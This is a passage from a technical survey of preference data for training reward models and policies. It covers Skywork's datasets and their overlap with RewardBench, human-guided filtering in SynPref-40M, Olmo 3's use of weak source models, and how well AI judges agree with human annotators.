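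With more filtering, Liu and colleagues later trained a model that scored 96.8. They did not release it, partly because they couldn't tell whether it was a better reward model or had only fitted the benchmark.

### The overlap with RewardBench

The maintainers of RewardBench then found that the collection shared prompts with their test. Lambert's *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* describes a search for runs of seven or more words that occurred in both a RewardBench prompt and a Skywork prompt. Most of the matches were in Magpie Ultra, which was surprising because Llama 3.1 had written those prompts from scratch. Lambert's best guess is that Meta had trained the model on some of the same prompts and it reproduced them. Some of RewardBench's prompts had come from popular training sets.

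Version 0.1 of the collection contained 5,402 prompts that matched prompts in RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons. The matches involved 673 RewardBench prompts, including 233 mathematics problems and 297 coding tasks, with the coding tasks spread almost evenly over six programming languages.

For version 0.2, Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra but not from the other datasets, which reduced the number of matching prompts by 4,957, to 445. Removing that many pairs would leave 77,016 in the collection, exactly the size that *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) gives for version 0.2, although its name still includes "80K". The clean-up removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but the remaining 445 match 460 RewardBench prompts, about two-thirds of those originally affected. Liu and colleagues considered these matches probably harmless, and removing them as well barely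 changed the results.

After the overlap was removed, the 8B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. If the overlap had inflated the scores, they should have fallen. One reason they didn't may be that only the prompts overlapped, so the models had not seen which of the test's answers was better. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench. They also used a validation set to decide when to stop the new training runs, which may account for part of the increase.

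Average scores on a wider set of seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, suggest that the removal made no consistent difference. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the team's second paper, reports that between the two versions the 8B model's average fell from 70.1 to 69.1 and the 27B model's rose from 70.5 to 71.2.

The rest of Magpie Ultra, which still supplies about 30% of version 0.2, may be a bigger problem than the overlap. *PaTaRM* (2025), another reward-model paper, reuses parts of the Skywork data but excludes everything from Magpie Ultra because of "strong spurious correlations". When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of 39 public datasets, the unselected Magpie Ultra ranked second to last.

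The same script also found 2,394 matching prompts in Nectar and 15,349 in the rival mixture of 700,000 pairs.

### Human labels to guide the judges

By 2025, higher RewardBench scores no longer reliably meant better reward models. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Sixteen of the top twenty used the same base model or very similar training data, much of it from Skywork.

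Liu and colleagues pooled 40 million pairs from more than forty public sources for their new dataset, SynPref-40M. Language models had written the prompt, the answers or both in over 99% of the pairs. Liu and colleagues first tried generating new answers to the collected prompts, but didn't have the resources to do it at this scale. The project therefore tested how far better selection and labels can improve a dataset of existing answers.

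The first stage covered about a million pairs and started from version 0.2 of the 2024 collection. For each pair, language models noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from an answer, and how to judge that particular pair. Annotators used these notes to choose the better answer. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models on other points but had to make the final decision themselves. They discarded pairs they couldn't decide.

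The annotators' roughly 100,000 labels were far too few to cover 40 million pairs. Liu and colleagues used them to find the reward model's weak spots and to show the judges how to label. They repeated the following steps eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on the judges' labels and tested it on the human ones.
2. They searched the unverified pool for pairs similar to those the reward model had found difficult.
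3. They had the judges label these new pairs, showing them up to eight similar pairs with human labels as examples.

The number of similar pairs *k* that they looked for in the second step depended on *p*, the probability the reward model gave to the human label:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

If the reward model ranked a pair wrongly, eight similar pairs went to the judges. If it ranked the pair correctly with 60% confidence, four went to them, and with 95% confidence, only one did. This concentrated the labelling on the kinds of pairs that the model had not yet learned to rank.

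In the third step, each judge voted several times, with the two answers in random order, and Liu and colleagues combined the votes across judges. They tested the method by having the judges relabel pairs that people had already labelled. Without human guidance, the judges agreed with the human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With the full method, agreement rose to 93% and 84%, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without language-model tools. The judges' examples came from the same human-labelled set as the test pairs, so some may have been similar enough to a test pair to reveal its label.

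### What a pair had to pass

The second stage sorted the remaining 39 million or so pairs without any new human labels. Two reward models did most of the sorting, since they are much cheaper to run than a group of judges. One, the "gold" model, was trained only on human-verified pairs. The other was the best reward model from the first stage, trained on the judges' labels. When this model disagreed with a pair's published label, the judges decided the label, again using human-labelled examples for reference.

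To be kept, a pair needed a published label that matched the gold model's ranking and that of either the best model or the judges:

| Gold model | Best first-stage model | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with label | Agrees | Not needed | Kept |
| Agrees | Disagrees | Agree | Kept |
| Agrees | Disagrees | Disagree | Discarded |
| Disagrees | Either | Either | Discarded |

A reward model counted as agreeing with a label if it scored the chosen answer above the rejected one by any margin. About 5 million pairs passed without new labelling.

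Over both stages, 26 million pairs passed and 14 million failed, so the process rejected 35% of the pairs that other developers had published as training data. Liu and colleagues caution that some of the rejected pairs may be sound, because the reward models and judges also make mistakes.

People checked samples of the results. They agreed with the published label on 86% of the pairs that the two reward models kept, and with the reversal on 92% of the pairs whose labels the models would have reversed. If the 86% rate held for all the kept pairs, about 3.6 million of them would still have a label that people disagree with.

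Liu and colleagues repeated the check with their two 2024 reward models as the filter. Agreement fell to 71% for kept pairs and 60% for reversed ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who cleaned the same pairs a year earlier with Skywork's best tools at the time would have got much worse labels.

### Curated and uncurated data

Liu and colleagues ran their data-quality experiments on an early version of SynPref-40M with 16 million pairs. They first trained reward models on the pairs as published. Adding 12 million of these pairs in the second stage did not produce a better model than the 2024 seed data had.

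They also ran the eight rounds of the first stage with and without human guidance. In the version without it, the best reward model and the judges filtered the pairs, but the judges saw no human-labelled examples. The table gives the resulting reward models' average benchmark scores:

| Training data | Seed data | Round 1 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs as published | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered, no human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
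| Filtered, no human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

The reversed pairs failed the filter and were returned to the training data with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. By round 8, they had added 4.0 points with human guidance and only 0.3 without it. Reversing a label helps only if the original was wrong, so the unguided filter probably removed many correctly labeled pairs along with the mislabeled ones. Human guidance raised the score by 4.8 points without the reversed pairs and by 8.5 with them.

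In an analysis of the first round, filtering a sample of new pairs with judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Giving the judges human-labelled examples added another 0.9 points. When people did the filtering, the reward model improved by 2.3 points.

But people without help did little better than the judges. In another test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had the language models' notes, and 74.2 when they could also consult search engines and language models. Most of the gain from human labelling therefore depended on the tools, which included the strongest language models of the time.

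Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the newest reasoning models as judges on the whole dataset. Fully automatic filtering might come closer to human-guided filtering with judges from late 2026, but their experiments can't show whether it would.

### A 1.7B model against a 70B one

The final reward models, trained on the 26 million kept pairs, have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The 1.7B model averaged 75.2 on the seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averaged 73.8 and is about forty times as large. INF-ORM is one of a group of models trained on Skywork's 2024 data or something close to it, so the comparison is partly between Skywork's old and new data.

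The small model had the higher average and won on five benchmarks, but it lost to INF-ORM on RewardBench (90.3 to 95.1) and RewardBench 2 (68.3 to 76.5). Some of its lead may come from its base model, Qwen3, which is newer than the Llama 3.1 used for INF-ORM.

A comparison using the same base model shows more clearly what the data contributed. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.1 after training on version 0.2 of the old collection and 85.8 after training on the new one. Its RewardBench 2 score rose from 71.8 to 84.1. The largest improvement was on the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more polished style. The model trained on the old data picked the better answer 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing, while the model trained on the new data did so 86.5% of the time. Adding reversed pairs from the 14 million that had failed raised the overall average to 88.6.

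The new reward models also trained better policies, which high benchmark scores don't guarantee. Liu and colleagues trained policies with several reward models and averaged each policy's scores on four chat benchmarks. A Llama 3.1 8B policy scored 33.2 after SFT. Reinforcement learning with the 8B reward model from 2024 lowered this to 31.6, while the new 8B reward model raised it to 40.9. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 40.0 to 45.9 with the old reward model and to 52.3 with the new one.

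The new dataset is cleaner and more than 300 times larger than the old one, so comparing them can't by itself separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. In experiments on the early version, more data helped, provided that most of the labels were right. About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough for an 8B model to overtake INF-ORM, and scores kept rising as Liu and colleagues added more curated pairs. In contrast, 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement.

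Their comparison of 39 public datasets supports the same conclusion. The best single dataset, a 2025 mixture from the Allen Institute for AI, gave a reward model an average of 69.4, while combining all the datasets gave only 68.9. UltraFeedback, by then about two years old, came fourth with 68.8, ahead of NVIDIA's much newer, human-labelled HelpSteer3 at 68.2, so its age seems to have made little difference. But the newest of the seven benchmarks dates from 2025, so these scores don't measure how well any of the reward models would rank answers from 2026 models.

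### Old pairs with new evaluations

The 2024 collection is still used alongside its successor. In November 2026, *Multi-Head ProbeRM* combined version 0.2 with HelpSteer3's 40,476 pairs. Removing ties, duplicates, contradictory labels and overlaps with benchmarks left 96,855 pairs. The dataset may remain in use only because it is free and familiar. Melikidze and colleagues tested its value more directly by comparing Skywork's pairs with newly generated ones.

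Other developers have had a current model reassess the pairs. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a generative reward model, which writes an evaluation of the two answers before naming the better one. Training one takes examples of written evaluations, but the Skywork collection has only labels. They pooled it with HelpSteer3 and two smaller datasets for mathematics and code, then had Qwen3.5-397B-A17B write an evaluation of each pair. The model listed criteria, compared the answers on each and named a winner. They dropped any pair where the model's choice contradicted the old label.

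*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same four datasets and the same model, but split the evaluation into four steps and never showed the model the old label. The model first listed differences between the answers, with quotations. It then wrote criteria from that list without seeing the answers again, so that it couldn't tailor them to favour one answer. Next, it applied the criteria, and finally it chose a winner. The researchers dropped a pair if the winner contradicted the old label or if a quotation did not appear word for word in the answer.

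Neither paper reports what share of pairs it dropped, and the share can't be calculated from the totals. Both give a figure of about 109,000 pairs, once as the number collected and once as the number left after filtering. Version 0.2 and HelpSteer3 alone contain 117,492 pairs, which suggests that 109,000 is the number left after filtering. But the two papers report the same total even though *RIGHTDIFF* applied an extra filter, which suggests that it is the number collected.

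*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of public preference datasets, found that an independent reward model disagreed with a noticeable share of the labels in most task categories. The 35% that Liu and colleagues rejected came from a much less selective pool, so it is a poor estimate for the 2024 collection.

Dropping every disagreement also discards usable pairs. If the old label was wrong, the developers could have reversed it and kept the pair. They also lose correctly labelled pairs that the new judge got wrong, which are quite possibly difficult and therefore useful. Both projects partly compensate for this by using only pairs that their own model gets right in two to six of eight attempts in the reinforcement learning stage.

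Agreement doesn't prove that the new evaluation is sound, either, because a judge with two options will often be right for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' written reasons with those of human annotators on HelpSteer3. When the judges picked the right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons were flawed 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 34%. These are rough estimates because Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the comparing. The quotation check in *RIGHTDIFF* catches invented evidence, but not bad reasoning from accurate quotations.

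The resulting reward models have different strengths from Skywork's originals. The 8B model in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* scored 75.7 on RM-Bench, compared with 67.3 for Skywork's 27B model from 2024, but it scored lower on RewardBench, with 87.2 compared with 93.8. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also changed the base model, the added datasets and the form of the reward model, so the differences can't be attributed to the new evaluations alone. Like *RIGHTDIFF*, their paper lists the training data as "Skywork Reward Preference 80K" without a version number. The training data in papers that report RewardBench scores may therefore again include some of the 5,402 prompts that overlap with that benchmark.

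## Olmo 3: why newer source models and a newer judge brought no gain

Liu and colleagues improved old pairs without writing new answers. A team with more computing power can instead keep only the prompts, have current models answer them and have a current judge rate the answers. The Allen Institute for AI did this in 2024 and got better data. When its researchers tried again in 2025 for Olmo 3, a family of open models, newer source models and a newer judge brought no improvement over their existing data. They saw an improvement only after they made sure that the source models included weak ones too.

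### The recipe for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

Tülu 3 is a group of open chat models that the institute trained from Meta's Llama 3.1. Its preference data follow UltraFeedback's method, again pairing the best answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one, but use newer source models and GPT-4o as the judge. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a talk on this line of work, reports 22 source models, including Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o. The policy, Tülu 3 after SFT, also wrote some of the answers, so the data were partly on-policy.

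*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on these models, directly tests updating old preference data. The researchers ran the prompts of UltraFeedback and two other public datasets through the new pipeline, replacing both answers and labels. DPO produced better policies on the new versions than on the originals. The final Tülu 3 data also beat UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points for the 8B policy and 3.3 for the 70B one. The report suggests that the 70B policy gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than it.

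The new judge probably contributed little. In a separate experiment, five judges labelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, and policies trained on their labels averaged between 56.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) and 57.3 (GPT-4o). The policy trained on labels from GPT-4 Turbo, the judge closest to UltraFeedback's original one, scored 0.3 points below the GPT-4o policy. Using more pairs from the old answers didn't help either, as training on every possible pair in UltraFeedback gave about the same result as training on one pair per prompt.

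The institute used nearly the same recipe for its next models. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), it paid more attention to licences and built separate datasets for the 7B and 13B models. Each dataset included some answers from an early version of the model it was built for.

### Learning from two weak answers

These recipes get most of their chosen answers from models stronger than the policy. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unnecessary, because the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than how good either one is.

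For their pilot experiment, they took UltraFeedback and removed every answer from a model that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on pairs of answers. This left even the chosen answers coming from models weaker than the two Llama models they wanted to improve. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the 3B model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0 and the 8B model's from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised the averages to 59.0 and 64.5. These gains are small, but they came from the weaker part of a 2023 dataset, and both Llama models date from 2024.

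Let μ(x, y) be the quality of answer y to prompt x. Geng and colleagues propose only that, for some natural pairs with μ(x, y_c) > μ(x, y_r), SFT on the chosen answer y_c would harm the policy or at best not help it, while preference training on y_c and the rejected answer y_r raises the policy above the quality of y_c. They leave open how many such pairs there are and what else the two answers must have in common.

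They tested the mechanism on a property they could count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one increased it to 81.1, because the model made nearly every word a heading. DPO with the labels swapped reduced the number to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in both answers barely changed it. So DPO can push a policy well past both answers in a pair, in whatever direction they differ. This is useful if the difference is in quality and harmful otherwise.

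Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting points into two classes. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on its cosine similarity α with the ideal direction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A student with similarity α₀ learns to prefer the labels of one teacher (α_c) over those of a weaker teacher (α_r). With a suitable learning rate and number of steps, the student very probably improves if

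$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,n > 0$$

The number *n* measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors. For a student at 0.8 and two far worse teachers at 0.3 and 0.1, the first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, and the student improves as long as *n* is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, which keeps *n* close to zero.

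The limit on *n* is lower for a stronger student, though. With the same two teachers and a student at 0.95, *n* has to be below about 0.02. If language models behave similarly, old pairs can still help a new policy, but with each generation it takes less noise to cancel the benefit.

### A 3B model in place of GPT-4o

For their main test, Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8B policy and replaced everything else. One small model wrote all the chosen answers, and the next smaller model from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. No judge looked at them, since the size of the model determined the label. This saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o ratings. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks:

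| Preference data | Average after DPO |
|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Tülu 3's own data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

The best of the cheap datasets scored 0.4 points higher than Tülu 3's own, a lead too small to mean much. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers in Tülu 3's data at 4.44 out of 5 on average, and those from Qwen 2.5 3B at only 3.98.

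However, Qwen 2.5 3B's average of 57.5 is about the same as the policy's, and it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, twice the policy's 31.2, so some of the benefit may have come from training on answers from a model that was better at mathematics. Llama 3.2 3B is a clearer example because it was slightly worse than the policy at grade-school mathematics (75.7 against 76.0), yet DPO with its answers as the chosen ones raised the policy's score to 81.5.

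The size-based labels were rough but good enough. They matched GPT-4o's labels 80.5% of the time, and when Geng and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers, the average was 62.9. The method also worked for OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and 54.8 with the judged data made for OLMo 2.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o score samples of their answers. The policy improved as the average quality gap widened to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, and wider gaps added nothing. Better chosen answers also helped until the model that wrote them was about as good as the policy, but brought little further gain after that.

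Two of the 21 pairings made the policy worse than it was before DPO. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers in these pairs. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because the policy then unlearns good behaviour.

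### The failed update

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem on a much larger scale. The institute's researchers were preparing preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, a chat model that answers without a long written chain of reasoning. They began by updating the OLMo 2 pipeline's pool of source models and replacing its judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1.

They tested each version of the data with DPO on an early 7B policy. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, leaves out AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of AlpacaEval:

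| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy after SFT) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 58.1 |
| Newer source models and judge | 55.4 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 44.4 | 57.8 |
| The same, and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Size-labelled pairs only | 57.6 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
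| Size-labelled and judged pairs | 60.4 | 49.8 | 61.7 |

The new pipeline averaged 55.4 across nine benchmarks, against 55.5 for the OLMo 2 data, which were about a year old and partly tailored to a different policy. Compared with the old data, the new data raised AlpacaEval 2 by 12 points but lowered six of the other eight benchmarks, including precise instruction following, which fell from 84.5 to 80.8. Without AlpacaEval 2, the new data were clearly worse, improving the untrained policy's average by one point, compared with nearly three for the old data.

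Ettinger and colleagues think that the new source models were too good. Nearly all of them answered well, so the chosen and rejected answers no longer differed in a way the policy could learn from. This would also explain why updating old datasets had worked in 2024. UltraFeedback's answers were weak by then, and the Tülu 3 pool still had enough variety to produce useful differences between chosen and rejected answers.

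This explanation remains a conjecture, because Olmo 3 changed the judge and the source models at the same time, and the table has no row for either change alone. GPT-4.1 might have had preferences that suited AlpacaEval 2 and little else. The comparison of judges for Tülu 3 makes this less likely, but that experiment used UltraFeedback's answers, whose differences in quality were easier to see. The judge's preferences may matter more when all four answers are excellent.

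### Putting the weak models back

Ettinger and colleagues introduced two fixes to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. They made sure that at least one weak model answered each prompt, and they always used the lowest-rated answer as the rejected one.

A made-up example shows why both changes matter. Suppose four strong models are rated 4.8, 4.7, 4.6 and 4.5. If the rejected answer is picked at random from the lower three, the average gap is 0.2 points, well below the 0.55 at which Geng and colleagues saw the benefit level off. Always rejecting the worst answer widens the gap only to 0.3. If a weak model rated 3.0 replaces the lowest-rated one, random choice gives an average gap of 0.7, but two in three pairs still contain nearly equal answers. Always rejecting the worst answer then gives a gap of 1.8 for every prompt.

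In the experiment, adding weak models raised the average by 0.9 points, and rejecting the worst answer raised it by another 1.1. Melikidze and colleagues saw a similar effect in their pool, where the gain from training was 0.017 with only the fifteen largest models and 0.112 with all thirty.

The repaired data beat the OLMo 2 data by 1.9 points, mostly because of AlpacaEval 2. On the other eight benchmarks the lead was less than one point. Ettinger and colleagues don't report results for the OLMo 2 data with the worst answer as the rejected one. The old answers might have done just as well with that change, in which case the newer models and judge contributed very little outside chat.

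Combining judged pairs with size-labelled ones brought the largest improvement. Each kind alone gave an average score of about 57.5, and the two together gave 60.4. More than two-thirds of the 2.8-point gain over size-labelled pairs alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBenchHard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. With BigBenchHard excluded, the combination still beat every other version tested by about one point.

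### What went into the final data

The finished dataset for Olmo 3 Instruct has about 260,000 prompts and three kinds of pairs. For the size-labelled pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The judged pairs came from the repaired GPT-4.1 pipeline. The remaining 10,000 pairs are conversations of several turns, which a language model built from single prompts by adding follow-up requests or earlier, related questions. The two versions of each conversation differ only in the last answer, so that the label applies to that answer alone.

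The two answers for each conversation came from one of two pairs of models, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B or GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had been one of the better source models in UltraFeedback, but two years later it was useful because its answers were bad.

UltraFeedback also supplied 22,303 of the prompts, about a third of its original total. Only the prompts were reused, and newer models wrote both answers to each one. The data for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, included 32,778 UltraFeedback prompts, which may overlap with the first set.

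The researchers also limited the difference in length between the two answers in some pairs. They removed chosen answers in which a model named another company as its developer, but they did not filter rejected answers this way because they thought a mistake there might provide a useful contrast. Geng and Lambert list models introducing themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen among the project's practical problems.

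Olmo 3 Think used only preference pairs labelled by model size. Too few open models produced long chains of reasoning at the time to form a varied pool, so Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B wrote all the answers. Ettinger and colleagues compared two uses of the same data on a 7B policy that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT on the answers from Qwen3 32B lowered the average to 64.5, even though that model itself scored 83.2. DPO, which paired those answers with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, raised it to 72.9, so the policy could still learn from the contrast with a very weak model.

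### Weak models on purpose

Geng and Lambert note that Hugging Face used weak models in a similar way for SmolLM3, a small open model, in the same year.

Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (*TOUMAII*, November 2026) applied the idea to tool calls, the formatted requests a language model uses to operate other software. Their dataset has about 4.5 million pairs. The chosen answers come from Toucan, a 2025 collection of successful conversations with tools. For the rejected answers, they gave six small models (350 million to about 3 billion parameters) the same conversation up to the chosen answer and had them write the next call.

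A program, not a judge, compares each new call with the one in Toucan and keeps it as a rejected answer if they differ. In one example, a user wants the price of Bitcoin, and the two calls are identical except that the rejected one has "USD" instead of "usd", which some software would not accept. Of 9.65 million candidate pairs, 46.8% passed this comparison and the other filters.

Pötzsch and colleagues acknowledge that some rejected tool calls may be valid alternatives. The dataset also has no examples where the right decision is to call no tool. They tested it by training a 3B model on four samples of up to 50,000 pairs, using a loss that was half DPO and half SFT. On the part of a tool-calling benchmark that uses real users' requests, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.6%, while an older preference dataset lowered it to 75.2%. These effects are small for such a large dataset. The experiment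 also can't show that weak models were the better source of rejected answers, because it didn't include any from stronger models.

Updating a dataset built this way takes little compute, because a developer can reuse the chosen answers and run a few small models to get new rejected ones. But small models are improving too, and each new generation will probably make fewer of the mistakes that the rejected answers need to contain.

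### Is the gap enough?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Geng and colleagues only weeks later. They trained the same policy, Tülu 3 8B after SFT, on answers from UltraFeedback, and measured quality with one of the reward models that Liu and colleagues had trained on the 2024 Skywork collection.

In one comparison, they held the gap between chosen and rejected answers at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale and raised the average score of the chosen answers from −5.15 to −2.98. The policy's result on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3 to 33.0. With a gap of about 1.4 points, better chosen answers raised the result from 21.3 to 28.4. When they replaced only the rejected answers, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8. They conclude that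 the policy learns mainly from the quality of the chosen answers.

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap between the two answers stops helping beyond a certain point, and Pan and colleagues may have tested only gaps beyond it. Even the narrow gaps Pan and colleagues tested were far from ties, since a difference of 1.3 points on their reward model's scale corresponds to a probability of about 79% that the chosen answer is better. Their own theory also predicts that DPO learns nothing when the two answers are alike.

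The opposite may be true of the quality of the chosen answers. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers helps only until they are as good as the policy's own. For this comparison, Pan and colleagues used answers from the original UltraFeedback, which were written by 2023 models, and many of the low-quality ones were probably worse than what the policy could write. Both studies find that better chosen answers help when the answers are below the policy's level.

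The size of the gain also depends on the benchmark. The gains of seven to nine points were on AlpacaEval 2. On three tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, improving the chosen answers added between 0.7 and 3.1 points. The failed Olmo 3 update followed the same pattern. Its chosen answers were excellent but hardly better than the rejected ones, and it produced a large gain on AlpacaEval 2 and little elsewhere. A policy can apparently learn the style of a good answer from the chosen answers alone, while other skills seem to depend more on the difference between chosen and rejected answers.

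In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason step by step. A 3B model wrote all the rejected solutions to mathematics problems, and increasingly strong models wrote the chosen ones. The policy's results in mathematics hardly changed, but it improved steadily in science and programming, which were not in the training data. Lee, Zhou and colleagues attribute this improvement to the wider gap between chosen and rejected solutions. But the chosen solutions also got better as the gap widened, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

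Another of their experiments shows how little is known about which differences between chosen and rejected solutions matter. They paired solutions from a single model and sorted the pairs by whether the final answers were right. A policy that scored about 71.1 in mathematics before training reached between 71.9 and 73.0 with every combination, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. So the gain didn't depend mainly on contrasting right answers with wrong ones. Lee, Zhou and colleagues had better results when they selected pairs by how well each step followed from the one before. The 5,000 pairs that differed most in this did at least as well as the full set of 16,500.

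*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent and most serious challenge to size-based labels. The study took the preference data for the 1B OLMo 2 model and had single pairs of models write new answers to the prompts. The original, judged data raised the model's score by 4.8 points on average, while the size-labelled versions lowered it by 0.1. Six other policies, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all improved with the judged data. When they were trained on answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B instead, three got worse and the other three gained little or nothing.

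Curci and colleagues blame habits of the source models that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the model that writes the chosen answers uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share *p_c* of them, and the other model uses it in a share *p_r*. Somebody who guesses the label from this feature alone will be right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the shares are 70% and 30%, guessing the label from bullet points is right 70% of the time. When all the answers come from one fixed pair of models, every example reinforces the same habit, and more data won't average it out. In a judged pool, answers from the model that favors bullet points are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. For one pair of models, a simple classifier given only the formatting of their mathematics answers could separate chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly.

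If this explanation is right, more source models should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues tried nine source models, ranked by benchmark results, and three of four policies improved more than with single pairs. All four still gained far less than with the judged data.

Their results don't rule out size-based labels in general. Qwen3 32B over 0.6B was one of the pairings that gave them disappointing results, but it improved the 7B Olmo 3 policy from 51.9 to 57.6. Their policies were mostly smaller or older, and they trained on different prompts. Their explanation does fit what worked best for Olmo 3, which was mixing size-labelled pairs with judged pairs from many models.

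### Policies, not reward models

All of these comparisons trained policies directly on the pairs, nearly always with DPO, so they don't show how good a reward model trained on the same data would be. Melikidze and colleagues tested that for size-labelled pairs.

There is reason to expect a different result for reward models. A reward model can quickly learn to recognize a 0.6B model's answers, and it then learns little from such easy pairs. In use, it has to rank several answers from one strong policy, and those answers differ much less. The close pairs of excellent answers that helped the Olmo 3 policy so little are more like that task, and they could be valuable for training a reward model if GPT-4.1 labelled them correctly.

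## Biases from the judge and from the models that wrote the answers

A judge's accuracy is hard to measure because people also disagree about which answer is better. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 preference pairs, has four human labels for each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on reward models, two of each pair's labels come from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and about 26% of all the labels are ties. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about the better answer on roughly 39% of the pairs, even after leaving out pairs where everyone was close to indifferent. The share was 24% on HelpSteer2, where three to five people labelled each pair. An AI-labelled dataset usually records a single winner for such pairs, so its users can't tell where people would have disagreed.

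### Agreement between judges and people

A judge's agreement with people means little unless we know how often people agree with each other on the same pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a language model judge chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people agreed 56% of the time, but the judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time.

The judge isn't much better than a person at picking the more popular argument. Its 72% is agreement with a majority vote, which is less noisy than the single opinions compared when two people agree 56% of the time. If each person independently picks the more popular argument with probability *q*, two people agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 56% when *q* is about 67%. A single person would therefore match the popular choice about 67% of the time, not far below the judge's 72%.

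In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, six people and a judge decided whether an answer broke a particular rule. The judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. These were yes-or-no questions about single answers, which are easier to agree on than overall preferences. The result gives some support to UltraFeedback's practice of asking about one aspect at a time.

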